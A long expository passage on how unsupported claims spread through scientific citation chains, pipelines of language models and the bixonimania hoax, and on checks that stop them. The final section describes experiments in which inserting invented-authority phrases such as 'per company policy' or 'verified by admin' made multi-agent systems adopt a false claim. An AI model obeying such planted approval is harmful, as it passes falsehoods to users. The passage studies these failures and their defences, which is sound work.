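Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways that citing a paper creates a new fact. In one case, a paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this transmutation, because a hypothesis became a fact without a new experiment. Of the 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine were what he calls dead-end citations, because they led to papers that contained nothing about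 it. Authors also cited brief abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers.

Authors sometimes cited contrary evidence as support for the claim. One of the independent laboratories had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in the muscle of three out of five patients, and only in a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

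Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true. He studied only one belief, and another investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17 per cent of the papers. He also simulated a literature in which every supportive statement acknowledged the contrary evidence then available. In that simulation, five of the six neglected papers became "authorities" by a standard network measure. This result is partly circular, because adding citations to a paper tends to raise its score on such a measure. The 94 per cent figure doesn't depend on the simulation, and better evidence probably doesn't explain it, because Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four popular papers.

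### Forty per cent of crops, seventy per cent of water

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to two figures that appear in the opening lines of many papers about water. Irrigation supposedly produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and takes 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and the ground. The researchers gathered 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that stated one of these figures or had been cited for it.

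About 30 per cent of the documents were endpoints, where a chain of citations stops. With so many endpoints, it looks as if many people had measured the figures independently. But only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for the figures supplied any original data. (In one passage, the 1.5 per cent refers to endpoints alone, which would mean fewer than 20 documents.)

| Where citation paths end | 40% of crops | 70% of water |
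|---|---|---|
| In a document that does not contain the figure | 40% | 30% |
| In a document that gives the figure without data or a source | 40% | 30% |
| Total without data | 80% | 60% |

A further 11 per cent of paths ended in documents the researchers could not obtain. The totals are rough because, for each kind of ending, the paper's formula counts every document with at least one path leading there. A document with two citations can therefore appear in both rows, and adding the rows counts it twice.

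The earliest source with data for the crop figure is a book by the Russian hydrologist L'vovich. He forecast that irrigation would need to supply 40 per cent of the world's grain, rather than of all crops, in the year 2000. Only one document in the network cites him, so most authors seem to have picked up the number elsewhere. At least six cited a 2014 United Nations report that does not contain it.

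Copied references could produce dead ends like these. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) recount in *Micropublications* that Simkin and Roychowdhury found authors had copied most of the citations in their sample from other papers' reference lists. Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues (2021) report in *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* that studies have found about 20 to 26 per cent of citations in biomedical papers to be inaccurate. Few readers would notice such dead ends, judging by a survey the same paper mentions, in which only 4 per cent of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read.

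As the irrigation figures spread, they became less certain nearly as often as they became firmer. In about 9 per cent of paths, an author turned an uncertain figure into a firm one, for example by citing a source that gave "40–45%" for a plain 40 per cent. In about 8 per cent, an author made a firm figure less certain. In Greenberg's example of transmutation, by contrast, citation strengthened the claim. Softening a figure did little to protect readers, though, because "about 40 per cent" still sounds like a measurement.

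Other authors kept the number but changed its meaning. Some wrote that irrigation consumes 70 per cent of the world's fresh water when the figure in their source was for withdrawals. The difference is large because some of the water farmers withdraw flows back and remains available to others. A checker that only searched the source for "70%" would miss this mistake because the number is there.

A badly sourced figure can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from existing datasets and models, they found that irrigation could account for 18 to 50 per cent of wheat and maize and 45 to 90 per cent of water withdrawals. The widely cited figures of 40 and 70 per cent lie within these ranges, although 80 per cent of the grain simulations gave a share below 40 per cent. The cascade made the figures look more precise and better tested than they were, but it is not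 evidence that they are false. The study may also overstate how widely researchers agreed on them, because Puy and colleagues searched for documents containing the numbers 40 and 70 and would often have missed those that gave a different estimate.

### The rumour experiment that became an eyewitness experiment

Psychologists have also misreported research on how stories change. Treadway and McCloskey's *Cite unseen* (1987) describes distorted accounts of Allport and Postman's rumour study in the literature on eyewitness testimony. Their *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989) explains that the study had been widely cited to support the claim that racial stereotypes can cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors.

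The participants at the end of Allport and Postman's chains had never seen the picture. The mistake about the razor could have arisen in any retelling, so the experiment cannot show what someone who saw the scene would remember.

The claim about eyewitnesses may still contain some truth. Boon and Davies (1987), in *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, showed 107 students slides of a knifing on the London Underground. The man with the knife was always white, and the other man was white for half the students and Black for the rest. After 45 minutes, the students wrote an account and chose between the original slide and one that showed the wrong man as the attacker. Those who had seen a Black man and a white man were less accurate, but only if they chose a slide before writing. This effect is much more limited than the dramatic errors people had attributed to the rumour study.

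Even an account that describes the method correctly can overstate the result. Macmillan's textbook caption *Spreading Rumors* explains that people passed the story from one to another, but it presents a frequent outcome as a general one by stating that they eventually remembered the man with the razor as Black.

Gordon Allport himself helped spread a similar mistake. According to *The Truth About Triplett (1898), But Nobody Seems to Care*, he identified Triplett's 1898 study as the first experiment in social psychology. Most textbooks in the field have repeated this, usually adding that the children in the study wound fishing reels faster in company. Both the claim that it was first and the usual description of it are wrong.

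### Why repetition misleads

Repetition misleads when readers count copies as separate evidence. Bayes' rule, which Griffiths and Kalish's learners followed, shows by how much. Written in terms of odds, it multiplies the odds of a claim before a report by a number called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)

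Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Aldry Bridge closed in 2018, which is odds of 1 to 4. A source would have an 80 per cent chance of reporting 2018 if that were the right year, and a 20 per cent chance if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4, so one report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance.

If the reader sees four such reports and treats them as independent, the odds become

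1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

which is a probability of about 0.98. But if the last three writers copied the first, they would have written 2018 whether or not it was right. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct probability is still 0.5. The reader has become almost certain of a false date on the strength of one report.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each later writer has a 50 per cent chance of copying the first report and otherwise checks independently. A later report would agree with the first 90 per cent of the time if the date is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60 per cent of the time if it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each report that agrees therefore multiplies the odds that the date is right by 1.5.

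| Chance that each later report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Probability after 4 reports | Probability after 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ten agreeing reports are strong evidence even if half the later writers are copying, but weak evidence if nine in ten are. A reader who sees only the reports cannot tell which row applies. The bottom rows are probably closest for the irrigation figures, because so few of the cited documents contain data.

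A copier can still add some information by refusing to repeat claims that look wrong, so a chain can correct some errors. Suppose a claim has a 0.5 probability of being true, and each of three copiers passes on 90 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones. If the copiers have different reasons for doubt and judge independently, a claim that gets past all three has a 0.68 probability of being true. If they share the same knowledge and would all reject the same claims, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is 0.56.

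### Where the comparison with models holds

The source of a claim can get lost in a chain of models, as it can in research papers, and the loss can be worse. A sceptical reader of the literature Greenberg studied could open the cited paper and find that it didn't support the claim. The later models in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no source they could check. If the input mentions a county engineering report about Aldry Bridge, a model without a search tool cannot tell whether the report exists. The mention may still make the claim more convincing. Ngatuvai and colleagues cite Putnam and Phelps (2017), who found that in-text citations moderately increased people's belief in trivia claims.

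Language models also change how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues' models mostly made claims sound more certain, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays made some more certain and others less, which is closer to what happened in the irrigation literature. Added certainty and copying can reinforce each other. If a tentative statement should only double the odds, the reader in the example should reach a probability of 0.33. If a model rewrites the statement as a fact, the reader may apply the full ratio of 4 and reach 0.5. Counting a few copies as separate evidence will raise the probability further.

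Discussions between models can also amplify an unsupported claim. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, honest agents kept citing a false account after the agent that gave it had left. Someone reading only the last round would see several agents repeating the account and could easily miss that it came from one.

Two models can repeat the same mistake because they learned it from similar training text, even if neither has read the other's output. Scholars who copy a reference often leave signs of it, such as a shared citation that leads nowhere, but this kind of dependence can leave none. A diagram with arrows between the models, like the one Xie and colleagues use, would show no connection between the two answers, yet the second would add little evidence.

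Greenberg argues that researchers can improve their chances of publication and funding by joining the prevailing view. He asked for 27 grant proposals related to the claim, received nine, and found citation bias or invention in eight of them. A language model has no career to protect, so these motives do not apply to it. An instruction to produce a well-referenced report might also encourage weak citations, but a developer can rewrite an instruction far more easily than a scientific field can change what it rewards.

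Greenberg suggests that scientists seldom return to a negative result because there is little more to say about it. A chain of language models that shortens a text, however, can lose such a result because it cuts many details, including ones that support the claim. To show citation bias in a chain, researchers would have to find that contrary evidence disappears faster than supporting evidence of similar length and prominence.

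A pipeline of language models may also finish before anyone outside it can object, whereas the beta amyloid papers appeared over many years, during which any author could have looked up the neglected results. But the pipeline's developer can correct the first input and run it again, which nobody can do with twenty years of medical papers.

How closely a chain resembles a citation network also depends on its shape. In a relay, a single source looks like many only if some model writes that several sources agree, as in the fourth step of the bridge example. Discussions and recirculated articles are more like a citation network, because a model can receive the same claim from more than one place.

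A model may count repeated copies of a claim as separate evidence. Omar and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept a medical falsehood when it came with an appeal to popularity, but a phrase like "everyone knows" is different from four documents that agree. A direct test would give a model four articles with the same false date. In one version, all four would cite the same note as their source, and in another, each would describe a separate observation. A model that became equally confident in both cases would be treating copies as independent. A third version could leave out the sources, as many pipelines do. The right level of confidence would then depend on how much copying the model had reason to expect.

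## What happens when generated text becomes source material

Once someone publishes a model's answer, later models can find it and use it as a source. Because it looks like any other document, an invented cause or study in it may be mistaken for something a person observed. (Training new models on generated text is a separate process, because it changes the model itself.) In simulations, generated text displaced people's writing in search results, and false details kept reappearing in articles that did not endorse them. A hoax about an eye disease spread publicly in a similar way, although people had made up most of what the chatbots repeated.

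### Generated answers in search results

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and write their answers from the results. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated adding those answers to the collection. Over ten rounds, generated text came to dominate the top results, and the share written by people kept falling.

Accumulation alone could explain part of this. Suppose people have written 20 documents about Aldry Bridge, four models each add one answer per round, and the search program is twice as likely to return a generated document as one written by a person.

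| After round | Generated documents | Share of the collection | Share of the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 29% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 40 | 67% | 80% |

By round ten, people's documents fill only about two in ten places, though nobody has deleted anything. The 40 answers contain no new observations of the bridge. If the first few answers drew on a document with the wrong closing date, a later search could return that date many times.

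Whether crowding out makes results less accurate depends on which documents the models copy. If those documents are correct, the answers will be repetitive but correct. Liu reports that *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, connects the build-up of wrong documents with repeated failures on particular questions. Average accuracy across all questions could therefore be high while a few questions keep getting the same wrong answer. The paper also proposes a way to balance what a search returns.

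### Twelve facts and their false versions

For his own experiment, Liu took twelve facts and changed one detail in each. In the false versions, the guitarist Carlos Santana was born in 1948 instead of 1947, people domesticated horses around 8000 BC instead of 4000 BC, and NASA held a 2015 briefing about Mars in Houston instead of Washington.

Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each wrote about every fact. Each model ran both writers in its own simulated community. In each of five rounds, a writer received twelve pieces of text and wrote an article of 180 to 230 words for a general audience. The instructions included nothing about checking facts.

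Eight of the twelve pieces were outside accounts, presented as community discussions. Six gave the false version and two gave the true one, so there were three false items for every true one. Two more pieces supplied context. The experiment varied only the last two. After two shared rounds, Liu split each community into two branches:

- **Recirculation.** The writers received the two articles from the previous round of their own branch.
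- **Comparison.** The writers received further outside accounts, again with three false ones for every true one.

Both branches received the same amount of text. Together they produced 768 articles, including those from the shared rounds, and each branch produced 96 in the final round.

Liu scored the articles for presence, rejection and endorsement. His four types of article look like this when applied to the NASA briefing:

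| What the article does | False claim present | Rejected | Endorsed | Present and not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only Washington | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States that the briefing was in Houston | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes the Houston claim and calls it false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that some accounts say Houston and others Washington | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is Liu's main outcome. GLM did the main scoring, Qwen rescored the final round, and Liu checked samples by hand. GLM and Qwen each scored some of their own articles.

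### More mentions, possibly fewer endorsements

These are the final-round results, using GLM's scores. The interval in the last column gives the range of changes that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Comparison (of 96) | Recirculation (of 96) | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete false claim present | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Present and not rejected | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
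| False claim endorsed | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| False claim rejected | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| True version adopted | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

Only the rise in complete false claims has an interval that excludes zero, so recirculation may have had no effect on Liu's main outcome, or even reduced it. The rise also looks less alarming because articles that rejected the false claim account for three of the net gain of seven articles. The other four came from articles that did not reject it.

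The fall in endorsement is also uncertain, but other counts show a fall too. Over rounds three to five combined, endorsements fell from 66 to 41 out of 288 articles. They fell from 19 to 9 in Qwen's scoring of the final round, and from 7 to 3 out of 16 in a small repeat with four facts and two models.

Most of the rise in complete false claims came from one model, Kimi. Its articles contained the complete claim 17 times out of 24 in the comparison branch and 23 times in the recirculation branch. For the other three models combined, the count was already 68 out of 72 in the comparison branch, which left almost no room for an increase, and it was 69 in the recirculation branch. Liu calculated the intervals by resampling the facts, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a different set of models.

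Endorsement also varied between models, falling from 8 articles to 2 for Kimi and from 7 to 3 for GLM, but rising from 3 to 6 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rise does not appear in Qwen's scores, so it may be due to how GLM scored a few ambiguous articles.

The effect of recirculation also varied by claim. With recirculation, the number of articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six to all eight, while the number that did so for a false quotation attributed to the German politician Heiko Maas fell from six to four. No article in either branch repeated the claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president (he was the 42nd) without challenging it.

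Models do not always reject falsehoods about familiar subjects. The models could almost certainly have stated that the television series *Friends* has six main characters, but the claim that it has seven still went unrejected in five of eight articles without recirculation and seven of eight with it. As with the film scenes in Dutta and colleagues' experiment, being able to give the right answer did not ensure that a model would use it when its task was something else.

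Endorsement may have fallen because the last two pieces in the recirculation branch were articles that often described a disagreement, while those in the comparison branch were extracts that usually just stated the false version. A writer who reads about a disagreement is likely to report one, so the models may have become more cautious without getting better at recognising the falsehood. Putting human-written articles about the dispute in the same two places would help to show whether generated text has an effect of its own.

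### One altered extract becomes "most posts"

All six regular false accounts were copies of the same altered extract. One article based on this material reported, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". The article counted the documents fairly, but it presented copies of one altered extract as a majority opinion.

This resembles the fourth step of the bridge example, where a model writes that several sources confirm the closing date. Liu's writer counted copies, though, while the last model in the bridge example invented its sources. The effect on a later reader could be similar, because when the article returns as an input, the next writer reads that most posts agree and may not realise that they were identical.

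In the comparison branch, however, most articles presented neither version as true. Despite the three-to-one imbalance between the two accounts, 25 articles adopted the true version and 22 the false one. Repetition seems to have affected which claims the articles reported more than which ones they presented as true. Testing this would require varying the ratio, which Liu did not do.

He also did not count new supporting details. The false claims in this experiment came from its designers, and the scores measure whether those claims survived. Someone could search the 768 articles for added details, such as a reason for holding the briefing in Houston, and check whether such details were more common with recirculation.

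### Removing the false detail from earlier articles

Liu's second experiment tested whether a false detail does harm when an article mentions it without endorsing it. He took the articles from the second round and replaced the detail with a vague phrase of the same length. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". He left the true version and any expressions of doubt unchanged. GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from both the original and the edited versions.

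The edits made little difference. This table shows how many of the 48 new articles in each condition contained the complete false claim without rejecting it.

| | Original articles as input | Edited articles as input |
|---|---|---|
| First run, GLM's scores | 35 | 36 |
| Second run, GLM's scores | 36 | 36 |
| First run, Qwen's scores | 38 | 34 |
| Second run, Qwen's scores | 34 | 35 |

Over both runs, the falsehood was about one percentage point more common after the edits, according to GLM's scores (interval from no change to a 3.12-point increase). According to Qwen's scores, it was about three points less common (interval from no change to a 6.25-point decrease).

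This does not show that the detail was harmless, because the outside accounts kept arriving and still included six copies of the false version. After one edit removed Houston from an earlier article, GLM again wrote that most posts placed the event there. It could have found the city in any of the six copies.

Liu also did not edit every earlier article. He changed only those that left the false claim unresolved, and two models had to approve each change. In the full set, which included three extra facts he used for development, he changed 28 of 60 earlier articles. The unedited articles stayed in the averages and diluted any effect.

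One of the extra facts gave a different result. In both runs, GLM repeated a false quotation in both of its articles when the earlier material contained it, and in neither when Liu had removed it. DeepSeek followed the same pattern in the first run, but in the second it repeated the quotation whether or not Liu had removed it. With the extra facts included, the reduction in Qwen's scores is 7.5 points, with an interval from 0.83 to 18.33, while the interval for GLM's scores still includes zero.

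Cleaning up old articles will achieve little if the same falsehood keeps arriving from elsewhere. To find out how much the old articles matter on their own, a researcher would have to stop the outside supply of the falsehood after the first round, then edit the articles in only one branch.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turned the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

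The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), includes the words "this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both thank a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery".

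Specialists had further clues. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, so no eye disease would have that name. The preprints give the wavelengths of the "blue light" as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The second preprint refers to skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose types are numbered I to VI.

The hoax preprints included fabricated supporting evidence, so a chatbot that found them did not need to make up its own. The first preprint's references include a "Bixonimania Research Foundation" and an international task force on the disease. The second cites a 2023 paper on managing bixonimania, although the disease was not invented until 2024.

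### What the chatbots added

NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* and *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, report what four chatbots said. Comparing the chatbots' answers with the preprints gives some idea of what the models added.

| Chatbot | What it said | Is it in the preprints? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The disease is "intriguing and relatively rare" | Both call it rare, and the second calls it intriguing |
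| Gemini | Excessive exposure to blue light causes it | Both link it to blue light |
| Gemini | Patients should see an ophthalmologist | No |
| Perplexity | It affects one person in 90,000 | The first gives this figure |
| ChatGPT | Which symptoms to look out for | Both describe symptoms |

The first preprint's abstract says that bixonimania affects "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals", so Perplexity probably repeated that prevalence figure rather than inventing one. The nursing article says instead that Perplexity reported 90,000 patients worldwide. One in 90,000 of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people is also about 90,000 people, so this number could be an error derived from the original rate or just a slip in the article.

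Only the advice to see an ophthalmologist is missing from both preprints. It may have come from the blog posts, but it is also standard advice for sore eyes. The advice implies that the disease is real but adds no evidence for it. In Omar and colleagues' patient cases, by contrast, models received only the name of an invented disease and supplied definitions themselves.

Some of the answers came before the preprints, which complicates the comparison. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV reports that Gemini gave its answer about blue light on the same day. The first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May. These two answers therefore cannot have come from the preprints, although Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that chatbots took up the disease within weeks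 of the fake studies. The answers must have come from the blog posts, the first of which appeared in mid-March, or from guesses based on the question.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text from the internet ends up in a model's training data. But Copilot answered only about four weeks after the first blog post, a short time for a model to have learned the word in training. It more likely found the post through a web search while answering. If so, a few posts were enough to influence the answer because there was almost nothing else to find about such an unusual word.

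The wording of the question also affected the answers. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which presupposes that it exists. Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing symptoms without naming the disease. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. So a chatbot could bring up bixonimania with someone who had never heard of it, but only after that person had given it several hints.

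### From a hoax to a medical journal

In November 2024, the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Screen time rose with severity, from an average of about three hours a day in mild cases to almost seven in severe ones. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint.

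They also wrote that research on the mechanism was "underway", although the preprint said only that further research was "warranted". The new wording implies that scientists are already studying the disease. Authors in Greenberg's citation network similarly turned a suggestion into a fact. The invented disease also gave a real observation about screen time a false explanation.

Nobody has shown that a language model wrote the sentence or suggested the reference. NDTV treats the case as a sign that researchers rely on references from AI, but the cited preprint was online, so the authors could have found it with an ordinary search. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the hoax had not read it, which is likely because the text contains open statements that it is made up.

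Bixonimania is a human invention that chatbots repeated and a journal then cited, so it is not a case of a model's own invention returning as a source. To document such a case, researchers would need a dated copy of the model's original answer and evidence that the detail did not exist before it. They would also need to trace the detail from that answer into a publication, and from there into a later model's answer. Chatbot conversations rarely leave a public record, so the first part of this trail will often be missing.

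Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the journal article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since formal medical text seems to make models more likely to accept false claims. But she did not describe comparing answers from before and after November 2024, so other changes to the chatbots or their search results could also be responsible.

The journal retracted the article in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it, when *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice, quoted by Tangermann, cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* is dated 10 April 2026, almost two years after the preprint appeared and a few days after *Nature* published its report.

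Corrections can also become source material. NDTV reports that chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment. A search for bixonimania now finds many articles about the hoax, which make it easy for a model to recognise. Even so, one correct answer does not prove that a chatbot has stopped repeating the falsehood. According to Tangermann, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* in March 2026 as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described it as real a few days later.

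## Which checks keep a false premise from spreading

The journal took 16 months to retract the bixonimania article, but the developer of a chain can stop a false claim before it reaches the next model. They can change what a model receives, what evidence it must give for its claims, or when someone checks its text. Adding a warning to the prompt takes the least work, and it reduced the error rate by a third in Omar and colleagues' study. Most of the other remedies stop only some kinds of failure.

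### Records of where a claim came from

Cao and Dou passed claims through five small open models in a row, once as plain text and once with a provenance record. The record listed the claim's source, the evidence, whether the evidence supported the claim, and the steps it had passed through. All the claims came from a fact-checking dataset that labels them "not enough info", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. These are the results after the fifth model:

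| | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported share of the text | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |
| Text means the same as the original claim | 63% | 97% | 31% | 96% |
| Text contradicts the original claim | 11% | 2% | 21% | 2% |

The records nearly eliminated elaboration, but they also made the original claim more likely to survive. If that claim had been a false premise, the record would have helped preserve it, although a later reader could have seen that nothing supported it.

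Much of the elaboration appeared early. In the same-model chains without records, the unsupported share was 21 per cent after the first model, which was two-thirds of its final value.

The models returned the claim in a fixed field, which may account for some of the improvement. Cao and Dou did not test this field without the provenance. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned every part of the record intact only 65 per cent of the time.

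A record stops invented supporting evidence only if someone checks what the record contains. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes between having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing a source that supports the claim. A record for Aldry Bridge could cite the county engineering report, which does not exist, and still look complete.

### Data in place of prose

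Developers can also make models pass on labelled fields, such as a closing date, instead of paragraphs. Many use JSON, a standard text format for labelled data. If there is no field for a cause, a model has less opportunity to invent one. However, a false date fits its field as well as a true one, so the format does not stop models from passing on a false premise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared several kinds of handoff. One model read an office request containing two mandatory requirements and wrote instructions for the others, which proposed settings and combined them into a decision. In one version, the first model had to quote each requirement word for word and restate it as a rule that a program could test. The program discarded any quotation that was not in the request. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks without an attacker:

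| Handoff | Decision met every requirement | Decision broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| JSON | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| JSON, checked by another model | 17 | 9 | 22 |
| Quotations and rules, checked by a program | 23 | 7 | 18 |
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 29 | 0 | 19 |

JSON alone made little difference. The checks prevented most bad decisions, but mainly by leaving cases undecided, and they hardly changed the number of good decisions. The last row shows that the remaining bad decisions came from rules the first model had omitted or misread. With two larger models, a version of the quotation method broke requirements slightly more often than plain JSON did (in 4 of 36 tasks against 1 with one model, and 6 against 3 with the other).

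These tasks involved lost instructions rather than false facts, but the same method could help with invented evidence. A model could not attribute a sentence to a document that does not contain it. It could still quote the wrong closing date from the note about Aldry Bridge, because the note contains that date.

Content can change even when the format stays the same. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes summaries that kept the required fields but weakened the restrictions. In handovers between people and AI, *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) found that structure mainly reduced errors and did not make the handovers more complete.

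Another option is to stop copying the data. In Ran, Wan and colleagues' *CaveAgent* (2026), a model writes code that works on tables and other objects held in a running program, so it never has to retype them. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised success rates in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.5 percentage points, though some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. *CaveAgent* includes only demonstrations of groups of models sharing such objects, and it does not test false premises.

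Sharing data this way should help most with derived errors, because a program can recalculate the affected values once someone corrects the stored date. But any sentence a model has already written about the five years will stay wrong, and a false date in shared storage can reach every model at once.

### Tests for each part of a task

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a planning model divided each task into parts and wrote tests for every part. Some tests were short programs, and others were written criteria for a model to apply. When a part failed, a worker model tried again, up to three times by default, before the planner revised the whole plan.

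The system solved 41 per cent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini as worker. A similar system had a model check each part against its instructions, without specially written tests, and solved 29 per cent. But GPT-4.1 alone also solved 41 per cent, so on these problems the tests mostly made up for the weaker worker.

One of the problems asked for a value of *x* for which this equation has no solution, whatever the value of *a*:

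(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The worker answered 2 and −2. The first is right, but −2 satisfies the equation for every *a*. A checker that was given only that step approved both answers. In the system with planned tests, a later step also received the original equation, and a program caught the mistake.

A derived error such as "five years without a bridge" would pass a test that only repeats the subtraction.

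Passing the tests was also weak evidence that an answer was right. The published error rates appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, 55 per cent of the olympiad answers were wrong but passed, and only about 42 per cent of the answers that passed were correct. On hard programming problems, the planned tests let through wrong answers in 23 per cent of tasks, compared with 72 per cent for the general checker. However, they also rejected correct answers in 22 per cent of tasks, while the general checker rejected no correct answers.

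### Checking every message

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues followed single falsehoods through whole groups of models and then tried to stop them. They count a model as having adopted a falsehood if it states or relies on it, and they measure the spread by averaging over the *n* models:

S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that model *i* has adopted the falsehood at step *t*. In a single run, each model has either adopted it or not, so S is 0.75 when three of the four models rely on the false date. The group has reached a false consensus when S stays above a threshold, τ, for a set number of rounds. Xie and colleagues give no value for the threshold or the number of rounds, so a developer cannot yet use the definition to decide when to intervene.

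They also give a condition for a falsehood to grow from a small start:

β × ρ(A) > δ

β is the chance that one model passes the falsehood to another, δ is the rate at which models drop it, and ρ(A) is a number calculated from the network of connections (its largest eigenvalue). In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no message ever returns to an earlier model. The condition therefore predicts no growth, yet in their own test of a five-model chain, a planted codeword reached 92 per cent of the models on average. The condition may be useful for discussions, but not for relays or simple pipelines. Xie and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic.

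One experiment tested how far a falsehood would spread without any checks. An out-of-date notice about a data source was planted in the first model's instructions in six widely used systems for connecting models, some of which included a reviewer. By the end, every model in five of the systems had adopted the notice, as had 89 per cent of the models in the sixth.

In two systems where one model coordinated the rest, an error planted in the coordinator reached every model, while an error planted in a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of them.

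In another test, a false claim inserted as an ordinary message rarely affected the final output. When the message included phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the claim affected 85 to 100 per cent of outputs in five of the six systems. Such invented approval resembles fabricated corroboration, although it also works as an order.

The remedy is a program that sits between the models and splits each message into atomic claims. It compares them with a graph of earlier claims, which records their sources and how they depend on one another. It then sorts them into three groups:

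- **Supported.** Claims that follow from confirmed ones go on to the next model.
- **Contradicted.** If a claim conflicts with a confirmed one, the program blocks the message and returns it to its writer with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- **Uncertain.** The fastest setting passes these claims on with a warning label. The balanced setting looks up those from influential models, and the strict setting looks up all of them.

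Xie and colleagues compared these settings with two simpler methods, one in which each model reviewed its own message and another in which a guard blocked whole messages.

| Method | Output free of the falsehood | Output free of it and usable | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
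| Claim checks, fastest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In one system, the fastest setting kept only 58 per cent of outputs clean when the falsehood was presented as company policy.

Detecting false claims barely helped unless the program also blocked them. Detection without blocking left 3 per cent of outputs clean, compared with 2 per cent with no defence, but still used about 35,000 tokens. The final check in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline had the same weakness, since it flagged errors that nobody corrected.

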